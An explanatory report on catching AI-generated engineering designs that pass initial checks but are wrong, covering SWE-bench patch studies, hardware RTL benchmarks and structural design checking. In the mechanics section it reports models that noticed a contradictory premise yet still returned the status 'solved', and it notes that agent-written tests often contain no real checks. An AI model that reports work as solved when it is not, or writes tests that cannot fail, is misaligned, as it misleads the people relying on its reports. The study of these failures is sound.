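# Detecting plausible but wrong AI-generated engineering designs during human review

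## What is a plausible but wrong design, and what does a reviewer's verdict tell us?

A plausible but wrong design is engineering work that passes its first checks and reads as competent but contains a fault. Engineers produced such designs long before computers did. The subject has grown because AI systems now quickly write program code, circuit descriptions, structural calculations and drawings in fluent, professional form, while a person usually still decides whether to run them or build from them.

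At first sight, a reviewer has little evidence that a plausible design is wrong. The code compiles and passes its tests, the circuit simulates with the expected outputs, or the calculation adds up and cites the right clauses. A correct design has these properties too, so the reviewer cannot use them to tell the two apart. *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering Practice*, an ethics case from the US National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE), describes an environmental engineer who used an unfamiliar AI drafting tool to generate plans for groundwater infrastructure. The engineer gave the plans a cursory review, adjusted some elements to suit the site and passed them on. The client noticed that dimensions did not line up and that the plans omitted key safety features required by local regulations.

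### Faults, and how a study decides what is one

Here, a *design* is any engineering artefact that others will build from or run, such as program code, a circuit description, a structural calculation or a drawing. Its *specification* is the statement of what it must do, which may be prose, a set of tests, a bridge design code or a logical formula. A *fault* is a property of the design that makes it violate its requirements. Clumsy names and inelegant details do not count as faults.

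Three rates describe a review. The *fault rate* is the share of submitted designs that contain a fault, and it depends on who or what produced them. The *miss rate* is the share of wrong designs that the reviewer accepts (the catch rate is one minus this), and the *false alarm rate* is the share of correct designs that the reviewer rejects. These rates have different denominators, which are easy to confuse. Knowing that a reviewer accepts ten percent of wrong designs, for example, isn't enough to work out how many of the accepted designs are wrong.

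To measure any of these rates, researchers need a *reference standard*, which is whatever they use to decide which designs are wrong, such as stricter tests, a second solver or a later bug report. The choice of standard can change which designs count as wrong. In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026) gave AI reviewers (models that receive a design and look for faults) 90 patches that AI agents had written for Django, a Python web framework. Every patch had passed the tests of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real bug reports. The researchers counted a patch as wrong if it failed a stricter set of tests called SWE-ABS, which gave them 60 wrong patches and 30 correct ones. After the reviews, they rechecked every label against written rules, using language models to apply the rules and checking the results themselves. Eleven labels changed. Eight patches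 went from wrong to correct, nearly all because the failing test required a detail of the official fix, such as the name of a helper function, that the bug report hadn't specified. Three went from correct to wrong because each failed on an input that the official fix handled but no test included.

Mechanics allows a firmer standard. In *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem*, Yang and Wang (2026) tested 14 models on problems about beams, disks and shafts, and kept an answer key only if two independent solution methods agreed to one part in a million. Most software has no such key, and two miss rates can be compared only if they are based on comparable standards.

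### Three ways of being wrong

The most obvious kind of fault is a breach of a stated requirement. The groundwater plans, for example, lacked safety features that the regulations required. A reviewer can look for this kind of fault by comparing the design with the written requirement. The difficulty is mostly in covering enough cases, since a design may meet the requirement for every input anyone has tried and still violate it for another.

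A design can also meet the requirement as written and miss the one that people intended. If the brief for a footbridge gives the weight of the crowd but not the rhythm of its steps, a bridge can satisfy every line of the brief and still sway. A reviewer who compares the design with the brief will find nothing wrong, and only someone who knows what the bridge is for will object. Whether this counts as a fault depends on whether "required" includes things the brief doesn't state, which was often unclear for the Django patches. Shen and colleagues had a language model judge, for each patch they finally counted as wrong, whether the bug report called for the behaviour in the failing test. Of 55 patches, the model found a clear requirement for 6 and none for 32. No human checked these judgements, but if they are roughly right, many of the acceptances that the study counts as misses were defensible.

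Finally, a design may rest on a false premise. In one of Yang and Wang's problems, a beam lies on a bed that can push it up but cannot pull it down. Under the given loads, the left end must lift by 3.49 mm. The flawed version of the problem adds a gauge reading that puts that end 2.84 mm lower than before, which is impossible. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic, accepted the reading and based its answer on it. The larger Claude Fable 5.1 wrote that the reading contradicted the mechanics and solved the problem without it, but still returned the status "solved". Three recent models failed to reject 12 of 90 flawed problems, and in 11 of those 12 they responded in this way, with a warning that software would miss if it read only the status.

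Recalculating from the same inputs will not reveal a false premise, since the arithmetic may be perfect. A reviewer also cannot assume that a model will reject a design that exceeds a limit the model can calculate. Yang and Wang (2026), in *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits*, found three models that accepted beams under loads 10 to 30 percent above the collapse limit, although the same models calculated that limit precisely when asked separately.

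### How review works in the three fields

In software, a developer or an AI agent submits a *pull request*, a proposed change to a code base, which colleagues see as a list of added and removed lines with a short description. Automated tests run on the change. One or more reviewers read it, ask questions, and either approve it or send it back. After approval, someone merges it, and it reaches users with the next deployment. Many teams now also have an AI review the change before it is merged. Both human and AI reviewers mainly see the change and have to imagine the rest of the system.

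Most software faults that get through do little damage, because the team can roll the change back. The more harmful ones lie dormant until rollback is no longer an option. Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026) traces the failure of Microsoft 365 on November 12, 2026 to a latent defect in its gateway servers. The defect surfaced only when planned maintenance had reduced capacity, traffic from Teams had moved onto the same gateways and North American use was at its peak, a combination that Microsoft described as within normal operating parameters. *Microsoft blames its Microsoft 365 outage on a dormant July bug* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the defect dated from a July update and that the outage hit 74 countries. *AI Is Writing Code Faster Than We Can Read It* (Woodruff, 2026) reports that the outage lasted 23 hours and 50 minutes, and adds that the usual tools for reversing a bad change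 were useless against one so old. Microsoft ruled out AI agents as the cause, so the case shows how much damage a missed fault can do but is not evidence about AI-written code.

The same caution applies to Amazon's outages of March 2026. Fortune (2026) reported that customers could not check out, see prices or reach their accounts after what Amazon called "a software code deployment". One outage lasted six hours, according to Wharton's *Governing AI Agents*. Internal documents mentioned a trend of incidents tied to AI-assisted changes, but Amazon said that only one incident involved AI tools and that faulty AI-written code was not its root cause.

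Hardware engineers describe a digital circuit in *register-transfer-level code*, or RTL, using a language such as Verilog. They also write a *testbench*, a program that feeds chosen inputs to the simulated circuit and compares the outputs with expected ones. They review the RTL together with a record of what the testbench has and has not exercised. Other software turns the RTL into logic gates and then into a physical layout. After further checks on timing and power, the layout goes to a factory, which makes masks (the stencils that pattern each layer of the chip) and manufactures the first chips. Siemens EDA's *2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026), a survey of 604 people working on chip projects, found that verification takes about half of project time.

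A firmware change can sometimes work around a fault in a finished chip, but otherwise the company has to correct the layout, pay for new masks and manufacture the chip again, which the industry calls a respin. Respins are now normal. According to Siemens EDA, only 5 percent of respondents working on custom chips reported success with first silicon in 2026, down from 14.4 percent in 2024, and logic and functional errors remain a major contributor to the failures. Siemens EDA reported 24 percent in its 2022 study, after two decades at about 30 percent, though the survey has since changed how it recruits participants. The 2026 study does not establish why success has become rarer or separate AI-written circuits from others, but it does show that serious faults regularly survive a long and costly review.

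Structural engineering relies on a second calculation and a signature. The British standard *Technical approval of highway structures* (National Highways, 2025 version, since superseded) requires the checker to be more independent of the designer for higher categories of structure. Another engineer from the same team may check the design of a simple single span of under 20 m. Category 2 requires a separate check team, which may belong to the same organisation, and category 3 requires a team from a different organisation. The checker must build an independent analytical model without exchanging calculation sheets with the designer, although the two may compare results as they go. The checker must also confirm that the numbers have been transferred correctly to the drawings. Both sides then sign certificates, and construction may not start until the approving authority has accepted them. In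 the United States, the engineer who seals a design must have been in "responsible charge" of it. NCDOT, North Carolina's transport department, teaches that this means direct control over the work and full professional knowledge of it. NSPE holds that looking over drawings after someone else has prepared them does not qualify, and it judged the groundwater engineer's conduct unethical for that reason.

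If the check misses a structural fault, the fault gets built. Fixing it then means strengthening, closing or demolishing the structure, and the first sign of the fault may be an injury. The British procedure also relies on the checker more than the number of signatures suggests, because the approving authority agrees the principles of the design but does not review detailed calculations. If the designer and the checker share a wrong assumption, nobody is due to redo the calculations later.

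### What acceptance is worth

The builder or user of an accepted design wants to know how likely it is to be wrong. Write *w* for the fault rate, *m* for the miss rate and *a* for the false alarm rate. Out of everything submitted, a share *wm* is wrong and accepted, and a share (1 − *w*)(1 − *a*) is correct and accepted. The share of accepted designs that are wrong is therefore

*q* = *wm* / (*wm* + (1 − *w*)(1 − *a*))

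With illustrative rates of *w* = 0.20, *m* = 0.45 and *a* = 0.10, a reviewer who receives 1,000 designs accepts 90 of the 200 wrong ones and 720 of the 800 correct ones. Of the 810 accepted designs, 90 are wrong, or about 11 percent. If the generator improves until only one design in twenty is wrong, the effect on *q* depends on which faults remain.

| Case | *w* | *m* | *a* | *q* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
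| Original generator | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.10 | 11.1% |
| Better generator, faults as easy to spot as before | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.10 | 2.6% |
| Better generator, remaining faults subtler | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 5.0% |

In the last row *q* equals *w* because the reviewer accepts 90 percent of the wrong designs and 90 percent of the correct ones, so the verdict carries no information about whether a design is wrong. This is clearer in terms of odds. Before review, the odds that a design is wrong are *w* / (1 − *w*), and acceptance multiplies them by *m* / (1 − *a*). That factor is one half in the first two rows and one in the last, where acceptance leaves the odds unchanged.

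The share of accepted designs later found to be faulty would fall from 11 percent to 5 percent, and a manager who tracked only that figure might well credit the reviewers, even though the whole improvement came from the generator. To find out whether review is working, someone has to measure *m* and *a* on designs whose faults are already known. Both have to be measured again when the generator changes, because a miss rate measured on last year's faults may not hold for this year's.

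Measured rates also show that the value of a reviewer's verdict depends on how many incoming patches are wrong. Shen and colleagues report "true success", which is 1 − *q*. For Claude Opus 5.5 at its high effort setting, 16.7 percent of incoming patches are wrong, and so are about 9 percent of the accepted ones. If half of the incoming patches were wrong and the reviewer accepted correct and wrong patches at the same rates as before, about a third of the accepted patches would be wrong.

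The formula omits the number of designs, which can undo the gain. Suppose the better generator also produces four times as many designs. The reviewer still receives 200 wrong ones, now among 4,000. At a miss rate of 0.45, 90 of them get through, the same as before. At a miss rate of 0.90, 180 get through, which puts twice as many faulty designs in use even though the share of accepted designs that are wrong has fallen by more than half.

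## How often is AI-written code wrong after it has passed its tests?

By the two main estimates, when AI agents try to fix reported bugs in real projects, between a tenth and a fifth of the patches that pass the tests are wrong. The lower estimate excludes every patch that the researchers could not decide on, and the higher one counts some patches as wrong that a reasonable developer would accept. Both estimates come from SWE-bench Verified and depend heavily on how that benchmark grades patches.

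### How SWE-bench Verified grades a patch

The original SWE-bench has 2,294 tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. Each task pairs an issue (a bug report or feature request) with the pull request that resolved it. An AI agent receives the text of the issue and the code as it stood before the fix, and writes a patch. The benchmark then runs hidden tests, which check that the patch fixes the issue and doesn't break behavior that worked before. The task counts as solved only if all of these tests pass. According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), software engineers reviewed 1,699 of the tasks, with three engineers on each, to select the 500 in the Verified version.

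The developers wrote the tests in their own pull requests to confirm one particular fix, and had little reason to anticipate how somebody else's fix might go wrong. The grader also runs only the test files that the pull request changed. Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, ran all of the project's tests on 877 passing patches from three agents of the time, CodeStory, Learn-by-interact and OpenHands. That alone showed that 68 patches, or 7.8 percent, were wrong. One of them changed how Django encodes session data in an older format, and apparently Django's own decoder for that format could not read the result.

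### PatchDiff: making two patches disagree

Existing tests can only find faults that somebody thought to test for. To look for others, Wang and colleagues built PatchDiff, which searches for cases where the agent's patch and the official fix behave differently.

PatchDiff first runs the project's tests and records the chains of calls that lead to the changed code. From these chains it picks up to ten functions that the tests call directly. For each function, it gives a language model (GPT-4o mini) both patches, the surrounding code and examples of how a call reaches the changed lines. The model has to reason about how each patch affects the function, then write a test that passes with one patch and fails with the other. It makes ten attempts per function and gets two rounds to repair tests that fail with both patches. PatchDiff then runs each remaining test 20 times with each patch and keeps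 only those that pass every time with one patch and fail at least once with the other.

PatchDiff found a difference in 29.6 percent of the passing patches. On average, 83 percent of these had passed all of the developers' tests. A difference isn't necessarily a fault, because the official fix may have changed something that the issue never mentioned, or the generated test may use an input for which nobody has defined the right behaviour. The researchers therefore checked 77 of the divergent patches by hand. They judged 22 to be certainly wrong and 4 to be correct, and could not decide about the other 51.

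They extrapolated from this that about 11 percent of all passing patches were wrong. This estimate is closer to a lower bound than a best guess, because they counted all 51 undecided patches as correct.

### SWE-ABS: building a stricter exam

PatchDiff needs a new search for every patch. *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) instead strengthens the tests for each task once, and the same tests can then grade any number of patches. The Django study in the previous section used these stricter tests, which are built in two stages.

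The first stage adds tests for code that the original tests never run. GPT-5 receives the issue, the official fix and its tests, and writes more tests. It then loosens any that depend on incidental details of the official fix, such as the exact wording of an error message. Next, a program traces which lines influence the changed lines or depend on them, and GPT-5 writes tests for those that no test has reached.

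The second stage deals with code that the tests run but don't check properly. A model alters the official fix to produce "mutants", which still pass the original tests but are meant to contain a subtle fault. Three models vote on whether each mutant is relevant to the issue and whether it behaves differently from the official fix. GPT-5 then writes another test to reject any faulty mutant that passes the new tests, and loosens any test that a harmless mutant fails.

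Yu and colleagues ran the new tests on 11,041 passing patches from the 30 leading agents on the public leaderboard at the end of 2025. The tests rejected 2,184 of them, or 19.8 percent. The top agent's score fell from 78.8 to 62.2 percent, and it dropped from first place to fifth. Much of the effect came from asking GPT-5 for more tests, which exposed at least one failing patch in 190 of the 500 tasks. Covering the lines that no test had reached raised this to 198 tasks, and the mutants raised it to 251, so checking results more closely evidently helped more than running more of the code.

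The two studies count wrong patches differently, so the rise from 11 percent to 20 percent does not show that agents got worse. Yu and colleagues count every patch that fails their tests, while Wang and colleagues count only those that a person would confirm are wrong.

### Are the stricter tests fair?

One task in SWE-ABS is to change how Django passes a database password to PostgreSQL. The official fix converts the password to text first. Twenty-five AI patches left out the conversion but still passed, because the original tests only used passwords that were already text. Those patches fail when the password is stored as a number. Django's maintainers would presumably want to know about this, but there is no mention of numeric passwords in the issue as Yu and colleagues summarise it. Whether the 25 patches are wrong depends on how much a developer should do without being told.

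Tests derived from an official fix will keep having this problem. Yu and colleagues inspected all 500 tasks by hand, found 53 with tests tied to details of the official fix, and corrected those tests before reporting their main result. Excluding the 53 tasks entirely reduces the number of rejected patches to 1,683, or 15.2 percent.

In a November 2026 recheck, Shen and colleagues overturned 8 of 60 rejections and 3 of 30 acceptances, which suggests that some unfair tests remained after the repair. By their count, SWE-ABS rejects 16.7 percent of all passing Django patches. If the same share of all rejections is unfair, removing them lowers this to about 14.5 percent. Adding the faults that SWE-ABS missed, again in proportion, then raises it to about 23 percent. The second adjustment rests on three patches, so it mainly shows that label errors can push the estimate in either direction.

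The fault rate is much lower if only breaches of the written issue count. The model that compared Shen and colleagues' 55 wrong patches with their issues classified only 6 as clear breaches and another 14 as unclear. The clear breaches correspond to a fault rate of under 2 percent among all passing Django patches, or just under 6 percent if the unclear cases are included. These are rough numbers from a small sample. Still, the estimate depends far more on whether "wrong" means "violates the issue" or "behaves worse than the official fix" than on which test suite is used.

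Defining a wrong patch as one that *violates the issue* is probably too lenient for most practical purposes. A patch that fixes the reported bug but breaks something else unnoticed doesn't violate the issue, yet no project would want it.

*What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) avoided depending on official fixes by having models judge patches for SWE-Gym, a collection of similar tasks that developers use to train agents. Models from two different families saw the issue, the relevant code and the patch, but not the official fix or the tests. They agreed that 484 patches that had passed the tests were wrong. The researchers then wrote stronger tests, which rejected only 264 of the 484. They could not add any for 81 tasks, mostly because every passing patch except the official fix was wrong, which left no second correct solution to confirm that a new test was fair. Strict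 tests can therefore reject some correct patches and still pass many wrong ones.

The benchmark's original tests are sometimes unfair too. OpenAI audited 138 SWE-bench Verified tasks that its o3 model did not consistently solve in 64 attempts, and found serious flaws in 59.4 percent of them. At least six engineers reviewed each task. In 35.5 percent of the audited tasks, the tests required details that were not in the issue. For example, one set of tests imports a function called `get_annotation`, a name that does not appear in the issue, so a working solution that uses any other name fails. In another 18.8 percent, the tests checked functionality beyond what the issue described. One task from SymPy, a Python library for algebra, describes a single bug, but its tests come from a pull request that fixed three. The 59.4 percent does not apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI chose tasks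 that a strong model had trouble with. If the other 362 tasks were all sound, about 16 percent of the full benchmark would be flawed.

OpenAI also found that every frontier model it tested could reproduce the official fix, or exact wording from the issue, for some tasks. This can affect the fault rate as well as the scores, because an agent that has partly memorized the official fix will tend to write a patch that behaves like it. Patches for unfamiliar code may well be wrong more often than these studies suggest.

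OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but later withdrew the recommendation. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an audit led by AI agents marked 27.4 percent of SWE-Bench Pro's 731 public tasks as broken, and experienced engineers marked 34.1 percent. Many of the tests were too strict, but some were too weak to catch an incomplete fix. The engineers judged weak tests to be the main problem in 9.4 percent of the 731 tasks, compared with 4.1 percent in the agent-led audit.

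### What maintainers would accept

In a March 2026 experiment, four active maintainers of three SWE-bench projects (two from scikit-learn, one each from Sphinx and pytest) reviewed 296 AI-generated pull requests. They accepted each one or requested changes, as they would in real life, and gave their main reason for any rejection. They knew that the pull requests had passed automated tests, but not whether a person or an AI had written them. The pull requests addressed 95 of the benchmark's 500 issues and came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.

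The maintainers also reviewed 47 of the original human patches, all of which the projects had merged years before, and accepted only 68 percent of them. The researchers therefore divided each model's score with the maintainers by 68 percent. If maintainers would merge a model's patches for 34 percent of the issues, for example, its adjusted score is 50 percent. After this adjustment, the models still scored 24 points lower on average with the maintainers than with the benchmark's tests, compared with 35 points lower without it. The maintainers would not have merged roughly half of the AI patches that passed the tests.

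The reasons for rejecting this half included failure to resolve the issue, damage to other code and poor code quality, such as verbose code or code that ignores the project's conventions. Only the first two are faults in the sense used here, so the half is not a fault rate. The mix of reasons also varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed many more tests than its predecessor, but maintainers also found more of its passing patches functionally wrong. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved on Claude Opus 4 mostly in code quality, where GPT-5 lagged behind the Anthropic models. As models improved, some of the remaining objections shifted from whether the code worked to how it was written.

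Maintainers approved only 68 percent of the human patches that their own projects had once accepted. A rejection by one maintainer is therefore fairly weak evidence that a patch is wrong, and these verdicts need a baseline of this kind to serve as a reference standard. The agents also faced harsher conditions than in normal work, because they had one attempt and couldn't respond to comments.

The newest model in the experiment dates from 2025, and the evidence from 2026 is more piecemeal. Miguel de Icaza, who maintains the terminal library SwiftTerm, estimates that 80 percent of the pull requests he receives now involve AI. In *What Maintaining SwiftTerm Taught Me About AI Contributions* (2026), he writes that over the past year AI fixes went from plainly wrong or superficial to roughly right. This is one person's experience with one project, but it fits the models' general progress.

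Results are less encouraging for specialised work such as security patching, which often starts from a *proof of concept*, an input that makes the program crash. Averaged over the agents in *PatchBench* (2026), 83.1 percent of patches stopped the original crash, but only 45.3 percent of tasks passed when the benchmark also checked for remaining security problems and normal behaviour. Nearly half of the patches that stopped the crash were thus inadequate. A single crashing input is a much weaker check than a test suite, so this figure is not comparable with the 20 percent from SWE-ABS.

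*Merged, Not Measured* (2026) looked at changes by coding agents meant to make software faster. Of 30 that projects had merged, 18 delivered the promised speedup, and 9 brought no significant speedup or slowed the program down. In 17 of 28 cases, the tests that came with the change also passed on the old code, so they could not have shown that the change made the program faster.

The tests that agents write are often weak. Banik (2026), in *All Smoke, No Alarm*, examined 86,156 changes to test files in agents' pull requests and found that 80.2 percent contained only weak explicit checks or none. A test without any check runs the code and passes as long as nothing crashes. Passing tests may therefore be much weaker evidence of correct code in an ordinary pull request than on SWE-bench, where the tests at least came from developers who understood the problem.

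### Faults in real projects

Benchmarks cover a few hundred old issues, while other studies examine the changes that organisations ship. The largest of these is *Characterizing the Quality Profile of AI-Generated C++ in Production* (Tran, Lewis and colleagues, 2026), by a team at Google. It followed 3.52 million code changes at a large technology company from April 2025 to April 2026. The company's tools recorded which characters an AI had produced as developers worked, so the researchers did not have to guess. The AI-generated share of code rose from 29 to 69 percent over the year. The study compares quality only for the C++ code.

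Four other studies used public repositories. Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett (2026), in *Who Finishes the Job?*, checked whether someone had to repair a merged pull request within 30 days. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026) compared how often projects reverted commits. *Safer Builders, Risky Maintainers* (2026) counted changes that might break dependent code, and *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) traced later bug fixes to the pull requests that introduced the bugs.

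| Measure | AI compared with human | Study |
|---|---|---|
| Review comments that block a C++ change | 1.92 times as many | Tran and colleagues |
| C++ build failures | about 1.3 times the rate | Tran and colleagues |
| Reverted C++ changes | about 0.9 times the rate | Tran and colleagues |
| Reverted commits, Claude Code only | 32% lower | *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* |
| Patches with a potential breaking change | 3.45% against 7.40% | *Safer Builders, Risky Maintainers* |
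| Merged pull requests that introduced a bug | slightly lower; significant in one quarter only | *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* |
| Merged pull requests repaired within 30 days | 3.68% against 2.34% | Takerngsaksiri and colleagues |

After merging, AI changes look slightly better than human ones on most of these measures and worse on one. In the study behind the worse result, Takerngsaksiri and colleagues found that the odds of a later repair were 1.62 times as high for agents' changes. This result deserves some weight because they compared changes within the same repositories and confirmed that the later changes fixed the earlier ones. They used a language model for most of the confirmation and checked samples by hand, finding that about nine in ten of the fixes it reported were real. Their pull requests date from December 2024 to July 2025, so the agents were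 old by current standards.

Most of these numbers describe changes after review, so they are closer to *q*, the share of accepted designs that are wrong, than to *w*, the share of submitted designs that are wrong. None is a fault rate in the sense of the previous section. At the company that Tran and colleagues studied, AI-generated C++ changes received almost twice as many blocking comments as human changes before they were merged, partly because they were larger. The median AI change had 89 lines and the median human change had 33. The low revert rate reflects the reviewers' work as well as the quality of the model's code.

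Reverts and repairs also depend on someone noticing the fault. The defect behind the Microsoft 365 outage in November had been in place since July, so a study with a 30-day window would have recorded that change as sound. The small percentages in the table cannot be compared with the 11 or 20 percent from the benchmarks, because the benchmark studies actively searched for faults, while the field studies mostly counted faults that came to light in use.

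### What a count of "issues" measures

Companies that sell code review tools publish their own comparisons, often in terms of "issues". CodeRabbit, one such company, announced that AI-written code produces about 1.7 times more issues than human code. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026), a study of what practitioners write about code review, lists this announcement among its sources, along with a blog post whose title gives the same ratio for "bugs", which are not the same as issues.

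Researchers usually count issues with static analysis, software that scans code for suspicious patterns without running it. The tool in *Beyond Bug Fixes* (2026) reports bugs, "code smells" (signs of poor structure), security hotspots that someone should review, and violations of coding rules. *Debt Behind the AI Boom* (2026) ran such tools before and after each AI commit in more than 6,000 repositories, and also counts code smells along with correctness and security problems. A vendor may use another method, but its total means little until it is broken down by type of issue.

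The breakdown by Tran and colleagues shows that a total can hide differences between kinds of warning. In AI-generated C++, 44 percent of the weighted warnings belonged to a category called "interface and coupling burden". Almost all of these were about header files, for instance whether a file includes exactly the headers it needs. Warnings of this kind were 15 percent more frequent in AI code than in human code, while warnings about correctness and safety were 6 percent less frequent. A vendor could therefore truthfully report more issues in code that has fewer signs of actual faults, and it has an interest in reporting the larger number because it sells a way to fix them.

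### Which faults survive the tests

Yu and colleagues classified 100 patches that had passed the original tests and failed the stricter ones. The logic was wrong in 47, and 35 handled the main case but missed others. Type mismatches, wrong boundaries and off-by-one errors accounted for 14. The researchers infer that models have largely mastered surface-level correctness. They may be right, but this sample isn't enough to establish that, because the original tests had already removed the patches with cruder mistakes.

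Of the 22 patches that Wang and colleagues found to be certainly wrong, half fixed the reported problem but broke something unrelated. Six worked for only some of the inputs that the issue covered. Three contained an unnecessary change, such as a repeated line that put duplicate entries in a list, and two had plain errors in the code.

One of the patches that broke something was for SymPy. In a mode that postpones calculations, the library refused to create an ordinary point such as (1, 2), and complained that imaginary coordinates were not allowed. The two fixes looked roughly like this:

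```python
# The AI agent's patch (simplified)
if evaluate:
    if any(im(a) for a in coords):
        raise ValueError("imaginary coordinate")

# The official fix (simplified)
if any(im(a).is_zero is False for a in coords):
    raise ValueError("imaginary coordinate")
```

The function `im()` extracts the imaginary part of a number. When SymPy postpones calculations, `im()` returns something that Python treats as true even if the imaginary part is zero, so the check for imaginary coordinates rejects every point. The official fix checks whether the imaginary part is known to be nonzero. The agent's patch skips the check when calculations are postponed. This removes the unwanted error, but SymPy now also accepts points whose coordinates really are imaginary. The tests still pass because none of the original ones includes such a point. The agent's patch is short and tidy, and nothing in the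 changed lines looks wrong. Wang and colleagues had to look up how `im()` and `is_zero` work elsewhere in the library to see the fault.

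## How often are AI-generated circuits wrong after they have passed simulation?

How often AI-generated circuits are wrong after passing simulation depends mostly on how much the testbench checks. In one test, researchers tried to prove that AI-written modules for real chip designs behaved like the original modules. Nearly all the modules that compiled had passed simulation, but the researchers could prove this for only about a quarter of them. The testbenches were very weak and some of the unproved modules may be correct, so these results don't give a typical fault rate.

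### From a description to a layout

In most studies, a model writes the RTL from a prose description of a circuit and the names and widths of its inputs and outputs. VerilogEval, the most widely used benchmark, has 156 such problems, ranging from a single wire to finite-state machines (circuits that step through a fixed set of states). The circuits average about 16 lines of code.

The generated code goes through several checks. A parser checks the syntax. Synthesis, the step that produces the logic gates, fails if the code describes something that no fixed set of gates can do, such as a loop of unlimited length. A simulator runs the code against the testbench, either before or after synthesis. Place-and-route software then positions the gates and wires, and timing analysis checks that every signal arrives before the next clock tick. Ordinary RTL simulation ignores gate delays, so a circuit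 can pass simulation and still be too slow.

Simulation is the only one of these checks that compares the circuit's behaviour with its intended behaviour. The later tools take the RTL as given, so they can produce a clean layout even when the circuit is wrong.

### Current pass rates

Models now pass simulation on most VerilogEval problems but do worse on larger or harder ones. In *CktFormalizer* (Xiong, Han and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol passed on 94.2 percent of VerilogEval's problems, 74 percent of RTLLM's 50 larger designs, and 50 percent of 168 problems from CVDP, a harder collection from the chip company NVIDIA. Other CVDP results are similar, although they cover different subsets. *RTL-Interact* (2026) reports 48.7 percent for a 32-billion-parameter model trained specifically for RTL, and in *Trace2Skill* (2026) the coding agents Claude Code and Codex each solved 12 of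 24 tasks.

Work on a real chip project means changing a large body of existing code. *HWE-Bench* (Cui, Hou and colleagues, April 2026) gave agents 417 real bug reports from six open-source hardware projects, along with each project's full repository. A patch counted as a success if it made a failing simulation test pass. GPT-5.4 succeeded on 70.7 percent and Claude Opus 4.6 on 68.1 percent. GPT-5.4 fixed 34 of 35 bugs in CVA6, a processor core, but only 64.1 percent of those in OpenTitan, a much larger security chip. Only 62 percent of the files GPT-5.4 changed were also in the official fix, compared with 93 percent for Claude Opus 4.6. One test is unlikely to cover all the extra edits.

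Scores are much lower on *RTL-BenchLS* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which accepts a repair only if software can prove that it behaves exactly like the developer's own fix. The best of eight models met this standard for about 12 percent of 108 bugs. The bugs and set-up differ from those in HWE-Bench, so the gap between 12 and 71 percent doesn't measure how many repairs pass a test but are wrong. The stricter rule can also reject good repairs, as can tests derived from official fixes in software.

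### Which errors the tools catch

In the NVIDIA study *How LLMs Fail and Generalize in RTL Coding for Hardware Design?*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) sorted failed attempts at VerilogEval into four levels. A *syntactic* error breaks the grammar of the language. Code with a *semantic* error parses but violates another fixed rule, for instance by driving one wire from two places. The other two levels cover code that compiles but fails the testbench. Such a failure is *solvable* if the same model passed the problem in at least one of its ten attempts, and *unsolvable* if it never did. One of their examples is a counter that should run from 0 to 9 and start again, but resets only after reaching 10.

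| Outcome | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.4 | CodeV-R1-Distill-7B | Qwen2.5-Coder-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Syntactic error | 2.4% | 8.4% | 1.2% | 2.5% | 57.4% |
| Semantic error | 0.3% | 0.5% | 0.6% | 2.7% | 6.5% |
| Functional, solvable | 2.2% | 1.2% | 6.6% | 11.8% | 4.4% |
| Functional, unsolvable | 4.2% | 3.6% | 10.0% | 16.7% | 19.7% |
| Passed | 90.8% | 86.3% | 81.7% | 66.3% | 11.9% |

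About 70 percent of Claude Opus 4.6's failures were functional, as were 90 percent of GPT-5.4's. For Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a small open model, only 27 percent were functional, because most of its code never compiled. Most of Gemini 3.1 Pro's failures were syntax errors, which makes it an exception among the strong models. "Unsolvable" is too strong a word for the last level, since the 17 models that Liu and colleagues compared together solved 150 of the 156 problems, although no single model solved more than 148.

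CodeV-R1-Distill-7B is Qwen2.5-Coder-7B after further training on RTL. Much more of the code reached the testbench after training, and the share of that code that failed there fell from 67 to 30 percent. Because more code was tested, functional failures still rose from 24.1 to 28.5 percent of all attempts. In a pair of 32-billion-parameter models, the share of tested code that failed hardly changed, from 24 to 23 percent. These results are more mixed than Liu and colleagues suggest when they conclude, from the rise in functional failures in this and similar cases, that such training only teaches models to write code that compiles.

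None of these failed attempts counts as plausible but wrong, because a tool caught each one. The table cannot show how many of the attempts in the last row have a fault the testbench missed.

### An adder that should stop at 255

Suppose the specification asks for an 8-bit adder that stops at 255, the largest number that eight bits can hold, instead of wrapping round to zero. Image processors use such adders because wrapping would turn a very bright pixel dark. A plausible answer is:

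```verilog
module sat_add(input [7:0] a, input [7:0] b, output [7:0] y);
  wire [7:0] sum = a + b;
  assign y = (sum > 255) ? 255 : sum;
endmodule
```

This code is wrong, although it reads like a direct translation of the specification. `sum` has only eight bits, so the first assignment discards the carry, and the next line's test for a value above 255 can never succeed. For 200 + 100, the circuit returns 300 − 256 = 44. Declaring `sum` with nine bits, as `[8:0]`, fixes the error.

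If the first input is *a*, then *a* values of the second input make the sum exceed 255 and give a wrong result. Adding these up for every *a* from 0 to 255 gives 32,640 wrong results out of 65,536 pairs, or almost half. A testbench that tries every pair of numbers from 0 to 127 runs 16,384 tests and finds no error, because none of those sums exceeds 254. Ten pairs drawn at random from the full range would miss the fault only about one time in a thousand.

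The later steps do not correct the error. Since the condition is never true, synthesis software removes the comparison and builds an ordinary adder, which is smaller and faster than the correct circuit. A static analysis tool may warn that the comparison is always false, but the warning only helps if someone reads it.

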